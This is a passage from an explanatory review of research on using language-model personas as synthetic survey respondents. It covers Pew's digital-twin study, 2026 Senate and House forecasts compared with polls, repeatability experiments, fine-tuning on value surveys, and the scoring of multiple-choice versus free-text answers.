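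However, unseen results are not always harder to predict. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the best result on polls taken after the models' training was more accurate than the best result on older surveys. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that new polls are easier, but it does make it unlikely that the models' performance on the older surveys came mainly from memorised results. Accurate prediction seems to require a topic that people have written about at length, whether or not the model has seen the particular poll.

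### Pew's digital twins

Pew's experiment is a useful check on Verasight's results because Pew does not sell surveys. Pew still has a stake in the method, since it polls people and maintains that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. Its researchers gave AI models profiles of individual people and had the models answer survey questions as those people's digital twins.

Smith (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results also varied by AI model. Shor and colleagues also found larger errors for Republicans, using other models and an older survey, so these errors probably don't come from one unusual prompt.

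Smith reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Both errors can occur when a model gives every member of a group the group's most common answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. The model would show 100% support in the first group and 0% in the second, widening the gap from 20 points to 100. If 60% and 55% support it instead, the majority is the same in both groups, so the model would show unanimous support.

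### The 2026 midterm elections

Unlike a poll on values, an election has an official result. Persona prompts should also do well on elections, because party loyalty predicts most votes. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races. The firm finalized the forecasts five weeks before Election Day, when no model could have seen the results.

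The researchers started with a table that divides the population into 21 million cells, one for each combination of traits. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The comparison below uses preliminary returns from November 5 and polling averages from the day Verasight fixed its forecasts.

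| 14 Senate races | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean toward Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Typical error without that lean, in points | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is the root mean square error. Its square equals the squared lean plus the variance of the remaining errors, which gives the third row (8.3² − 5.7² ≈ 6.0²). About two thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods comes from the synthetic respondents' stronger lean toward Republicans. Without that stronger lean, they would have been only a little worse than the polls at telling the states apart.

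An error of 8.3 points in the margin between two candidates is an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share, which is typical of a random sample of about 145 voters. The polling averages were only as accurate as a random sample of about 245 voters, even though real polls interview many more people. Most of the polls' error therefore came from sources other than random sampling, such as unrepresentative respondents or voters who changed their minds in the last five weeks. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls across the 2026 elections captured the direction of the result but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

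The synthetic forecasts may have leaned further in the same direction because their personas came from a table fitted to the 2024 electorate. The largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Past votes and party loyalty are least informative about these groups, so a model that relied on that information would do worst on them.

Fourteen races in one election are a small test, especially since a national swing moves them all together. One method called only one more winner than the other. The result is stronger evidence against replacing polls with personas than for any exact difference in accuracy. The synthetic forecasts also depended on human data, because the table included the 2024 results and the party figures. Part of their accuracy must come from that table, and a forecast from the same table without a language model would show how much.

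Political scientists Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) ran a different persona forecast for the House elections in *Polling Without People*, and their estimate was far more Democratic than the polls. They gave each persona a biography, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then worked through several steps, based on research into how people answer survey questions, before deciding whether the persona would vote and for whom. The researchers turned the answers into national and district estimates with multilevel regression and post-stratification, which estimates how each type of person votes and weights the types by their numbers in each place.

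The added detail moved the estimates further toward the Democrats than demographic facts alone did. The polls supported a shift in that direction, but the estimates overshot, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7. Because polls generally understated the Democrats, the forecast's error against the actual result was probably somewhat less than 10 points. Personas that formed their judgments from news gave the Democrats a larger lead than those without news, though with substantial uncertainty. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which addition caused the overshoot.

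One of these forecasts leaned too far toward Republicans and the other apparently too far toward Democrats. Pollsters therefore can't assume that language models lean left and correct every forecast by the same amount. The lean depends on the personas, the model and the procedure, so pollsters have to measure it each time with human data.

The Senate test's results also differ from Pew's on the differences between groups. Verasight compared its simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll and found that the differences mostly ran in the right direction (a correlation of 0.79) but were too small. The method of reading the model's answers may explain part of the discrepancy. Verasight used each simulated voter's probabilities, whereas counting only the likelier choice turns a small lead within a group into unanimity. Some groups also vote so differently in reality that a model has less room to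 overstate the gap than it has on most opinion questions.

### Samples that agree with themselves

An experiment by Steffen Jahn and three colleagues shows why rerunning a synthetic survey is a poor test for a company that has no election result to check against. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises the experiment, which repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. The researchers collected three samples of real people through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The survey had 123 variables, and the data contain 11,648 observations in total.

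The researchers generated synthetic respondents in three ways and checked how consistently each reproduced its own results from wave to wave.

| Source of the answers | Average pass rate on consistency checks |
|---|---|
| One prompt for a whole batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

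The best synthetic method was almost as repeatable as the human survey. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every synthetic condition. The more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than they improved repeatability. Repeating a survey reveals random error but not a bias that every run shares.

Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable across waves, but views of specific products, multi-question scales, and relationships between variables were much less stable. Researchers studying which opinions go together would therefore have trouble reproducing even the model's own answer.

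The topic is shopping rather than values. Prolific respondents are also not a representative sample of the public, so some of the disagreement may reflect who joined the human samples. Even if so, repeatability would not show that a result is accurate, because the same synthetic sample can't match two different human populations.

### Where fine-tuned models have not been tested

These experiments all tested prompted models, with one possible exception. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarises earlier work in which Verasight sent real human responses to a model "to fine-tune the models", and reports difficulties. The quoted phrase could mean training the weights or only adding answers to the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about survey fine-tuning.

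Memorised poll results are less of a problem when comparing prompting with fine-tuning than when judging either one alone. If a base model's training data included the results of a Pew poll, both its prompted and its fine-tuned versions have access to them. The comparison would still be unfair if fine-tuning improved the model's recall of published figures, because the fine-tuned model would then seem to have learned more about people than it had.

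New polls would also test whether a fine-tuned model's predictions go out of date. A model trained on answers from 2024 learns the opinions of that year, so it might mispredict young or independent voters if their views later shift, as may have happened with Verasight's personas. Adding recent results to the prompt is an easy way to update a model, while updating the weights requires another round of training.

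A fair test would train a model only on polls from before a fixed date, then compare its predictions for later polls with those of the same model without that training, prompted in several ways. For questions that pollsters ask repeatedly, such as presidential approval, the test should also include the last published result as a baseline, because a method that can't beat that result adds nothing, however small its error.

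### From questionnaires to actions

In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model to answer questions about values also changes its behaviour outside questionnaires. They first built a value profile for each of several open models by having it rate descriptions related to 20 human values. They then fine-tuned the models on value survey questions to change those profiles.

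Nie and colleagues tested the trained models on survey questions they had held back from training. They also had the models make moral judgments about situations taken from Reddit posts and choose actions in text-based adventure games. They found that training changed the survey answers and also substantially shifted the judgments and game actions toward the trained values, so training on questionnaires can teach a model more than which option to pick.

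This evidence concerns whether a model can be steered toward a set of values, not whether it matches a population. A model steered toward security might choose the cautious action in every game, even if only 60% of people would. To measure distributional alignment, researchers would need to have people play the same games and compare how often people and the model choose each action.

Transfer may also depend on how closely the new task relates to values. Judging a moral conflict draws on the values a questionnaire covers, but training on opinion polls did not prepare Krsteski and colleagues' model to write food diaries.

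A simulated person's actions should not follow survey answers perfectly, because real people's actions don't. In Park and colleagues' study, knowing a person's interview and survey answers greatly improved predictions of other survey answers but not of choices in games for real money. A model that always acted on its stated values would be more consistent than the people it represents. That consistency might be welcome in an assistant, but it would mislead a researcher using the model to predict behaviour.

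### Answers with and without options

Multiple-choice questions also force a model to take a position that it might not take in ordinary use. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* with a popular online test that asks people to agree or disagree with 62 political statements and offers no neutral option. Most earlier studies had instructed models to pick one of the options. Without that instruction, models gave substantially different answers. The answers also changed depending on how the researchers forced a choice, how they worded the statements, and whether models could write freely.

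Dierking and colleagues' one-sided models looked much less steerable on multiple-choice questions than in free text. The reverse could also happen if a model picked the right option for a persona but then wrote a bland, balanced paragraph that no such person would write. Free text does not remove the errors found in surveys. When Grief-Albert and colleagues let assistants answer Pew questions in their own words, the results were on average no closer to the public's than uniform guessing.

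A multiple-choice test suits a model used for polling, because a pollster wants to know the share of people who would choose each option. But an assistant mostly writes text, so its questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence about the views its users will read.

However, free text is harder to score. Suppose half of a city's residents want more car-free streets and half don't. One model writes ten balanced essays, and another writes five for each side. If a judge rates each essay from −1 (against) to 1 (in favor), both models average 0, but only the second reproduces the disagreement. Researchers therefore need to rate each text separately and compare the whole spread of ratings, as they would with survey answers.

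The ratings usually come from another language model, which can misread a text or favor certain phrasings. Most surveys also record only the option a person chose, so there is no human text to compare with the model's. For a fair comparison, people would write answers to the same questions, and one judge would rate both sets without knowing who wrote which. The judge's mistakes would cancel out only if it misread both sets in the same way.
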